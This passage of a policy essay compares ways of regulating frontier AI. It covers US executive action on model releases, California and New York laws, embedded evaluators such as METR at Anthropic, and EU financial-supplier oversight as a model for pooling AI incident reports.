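In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Conner had argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that no single step amounted to licensing, but that once the government had forced one developer to withdraw its models, others could hardly treat the government's requests as optional.

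The White House disagrees with Conner. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that an official said the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. It also reports that the administration had begun to decide who got early access to new models. Industry executives seem closer to Conner's view. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that they thought it would be risky to skip the review.

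Conner is right about the effect on developers, but an ordinary licensing system would treat them better. An applicant could read the criteria, get a decision with reasons and appeal it. The administration, by contrast, finished its framework in August and has kept it secret. Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes the export letter to Anthropic as "standardless" and based on disputed technical facts. Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a ban would hurt Britain's AI Security Institute.

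The framework also covers few models. Ramkumar's sources said it applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American models that anyone can download. A model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking might therefore escape review. Even hacking ability is hard to judge from the model alone. Nguyen warns in *The AI Security Executive Order Is Finally Here* that a model can look unremarkable in isolated tests but become a powerful hacking tool once somebody connects it to other software.

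No sector regulator could have taken two models off the market within three days of a release. But the episode also shows the danger of pressure from the government, which theories of industry capture leave out. The Center for American Progress article describes a hypothetical administration that gives one political party's national committee early access to a model and refuses the other's. The article says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

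Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something similar. He argued in June that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. The executive order may be a first step towards such a law. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order provides for a government benchmark of dangerous abilities, which a mandatory system would need.

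### State laws

Several months before the federal order, California became the first American state with a law aimed at frontier developers. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and they must send the state the incident reports and summaries of internal use described earlier. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

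That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, and the law gives no official the power to delay a release. It mainly requires developers to write down their plans, so that employees, journalists and prosecutors can compare those plans with what the developers did.

New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. It provides for an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A government that doesn't want to build a new agency could copy this. The office would inherit the existing regulator's lawyers and inspection experience, but it would still have to find engineers, and banking supervisors may not give it much attention.

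State laws also have an uncertain future. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a group to sue states over their AI laws, and made some federal funding depend on those laws, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). In the same order, he asked White House advisers to work with Congress on a federal law that would override state ones (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage other states from passing AI laws.

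### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outsiders need such access because the company can't publish everything relevant to safety. It compares the arrangement with the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks.

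Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

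The first results show that this access is useful but limited. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and interviewed about 15 employees. They took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but thought the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

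Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That may be a fair reason to keep evidence from the public, but a government regulator could read it in confidence.

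METR published a disagreement with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automating AI research.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that OpenAI and another AI company wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

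Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, the team is small, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public weakens the objection that it lacks independence. The objection that it lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR can only publish what it finds, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank. A law could give evaluators a right of access and let a regulator read their unredacted reports. Anthropic set 15 December as its target for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators.

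### The same tests for all three arrangements

| | Sector regulators alone | One central body | Central body for models, sector bodies for uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reach over developers | Mostly indirect, through their customers | Direct | Direct |
| Technical skill | Thin outside the largest regulators | Concentrated | Concentrated at the centre, for others to borrow |
| Knowledge of context | Strong | Weak at first | Strong, if the bodies share it |
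| Exposure to capture | Many targets, each closest to its own industry | One target for developers and politicians | One main target, with other regulators to object |
| Speed | Fast where existing powers fit | Slow to create, then fast | Slower when two bodies must agree |
| Risks outside every sector | Poor cover | Good cover | Good cover |

A central regulator would know less than sector regulators about how AI is used in each field, and acquiring that knowledge would be expensive. Suppose it tests a model update and finds that the share of answers with made-up details has risen from 1% to 2%. That might be acceptable in a phone company's customer service but not in a hospital's medical notes. To make that judgment in every field, the regulator would need to hire clinicians, bankers and telecoms specialists, which would make it much like a merger of the existing regulators.

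Regulatory capture is more worrying when developers have to win over only one body. Sector regulators could act as a check, because a health regulator that keeps finding invented doses in AI-written medical notes has good reason to complain about a lenient AI Office. For the check to work, the health regulator needs a right to a public answer from the AI Office. The check would also offer some protection against a government that used the central body to reward or punish particular developers.

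How fast a regulator can act depends largely on whether it already has a suitable power. The FCC applied its existing law to AI voices in less than three months, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in days. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the AI Act more than five years before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A country that starts work now on a law to create a central regulator will still depend on its sector regulators for years.

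The combined arrangement has its own difficulty in deciding who is responsible when a bank alters a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Few banks will come near that threshold. If a bank's small change makes a model give bad advice, the AI Office may blame the change and the financial supervisor may blame the model. They would need to test the model with and without the change to find the cause.

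Even so, the combined arrangement does best, because only it has both direct power over developers and people who already understand each use of AI. Sector regulators with somewhat stronger powers might do almost as well at lower cost if nearly all of the worst harm comes from firms using AI badly, but they would not be enough if a serious share comes from misuse by individuals or from models inside the developer's own company.

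### Connecting the two levels

Financial supervisors in the EU already share oversight of common suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, every financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts. Three European authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, use the registers to identify critical suppliers, and one of the three leads the oversight of each supplier. The lead authority can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

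The recommendations aren't binding, but if a supplier ignores one, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service. In November 2025 the authorities named their first 19 critical suppliers, which included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It is too early to tell whether this oversight has prevented any failures. Like Britain's regime for critical third parties, it focuses on resilience, not the accuracy of a model's answers.

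The registers may prove more useful for AI than the inspections, because they could show which banks depend on the same model. But such data is hard to collect. In a trial the authorities ran in 2024 with about a thousand firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed every data quality check, though half of the rest failed fewer than five of the 116 checks. The firms were recording contracts they had signed themselves, and they would find it harder to record which version of a model runs inside a supplier's product.

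Pooling incident reports has been tried less. The June executive order created a shared clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to FAI, a technology think tank, and the White House launched it with private companies in July. The clearinghouse could help a bank and a power company learn of the same flaw, but it is not meant for reports that a chatbot misstated a penalty or a dose. From 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of its incident reports, but in anonymised form, so a health regulator elsewhere may not learn which model was at fault.

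No government has yet pooled reports of everyday AI errors from different sectors and grouped them by model, so nobody knows how well the earlier example with 16 regulators would work in practice. There is a partial precedent in American aviation, where NASA has collected more than two million confidential safety reports from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. People report their own mistakes partly because NASA isn't their regulator. An AI version could also keep the reports separate from enforcement, though deployers would still have to name the model.

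European financial supervisors share technical staff. Joint teams from the European authorities and national supervisors examine critical suppliers, so a small country's supervisor can take part in an examination it couldn't carry out alone. The AI Act similarly lets national authorities call on the independent scientific experts who advise the AI Office. There is no public evidence that either arrangement catches faults in general-purpose models.

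A central AI regulator could also borrow experts from sector regulators. The AI Office's engineers can run thousands of medical questions through a new version of a model, but they need a clinician from a health regulator to identify which wrong answers could kill someone.
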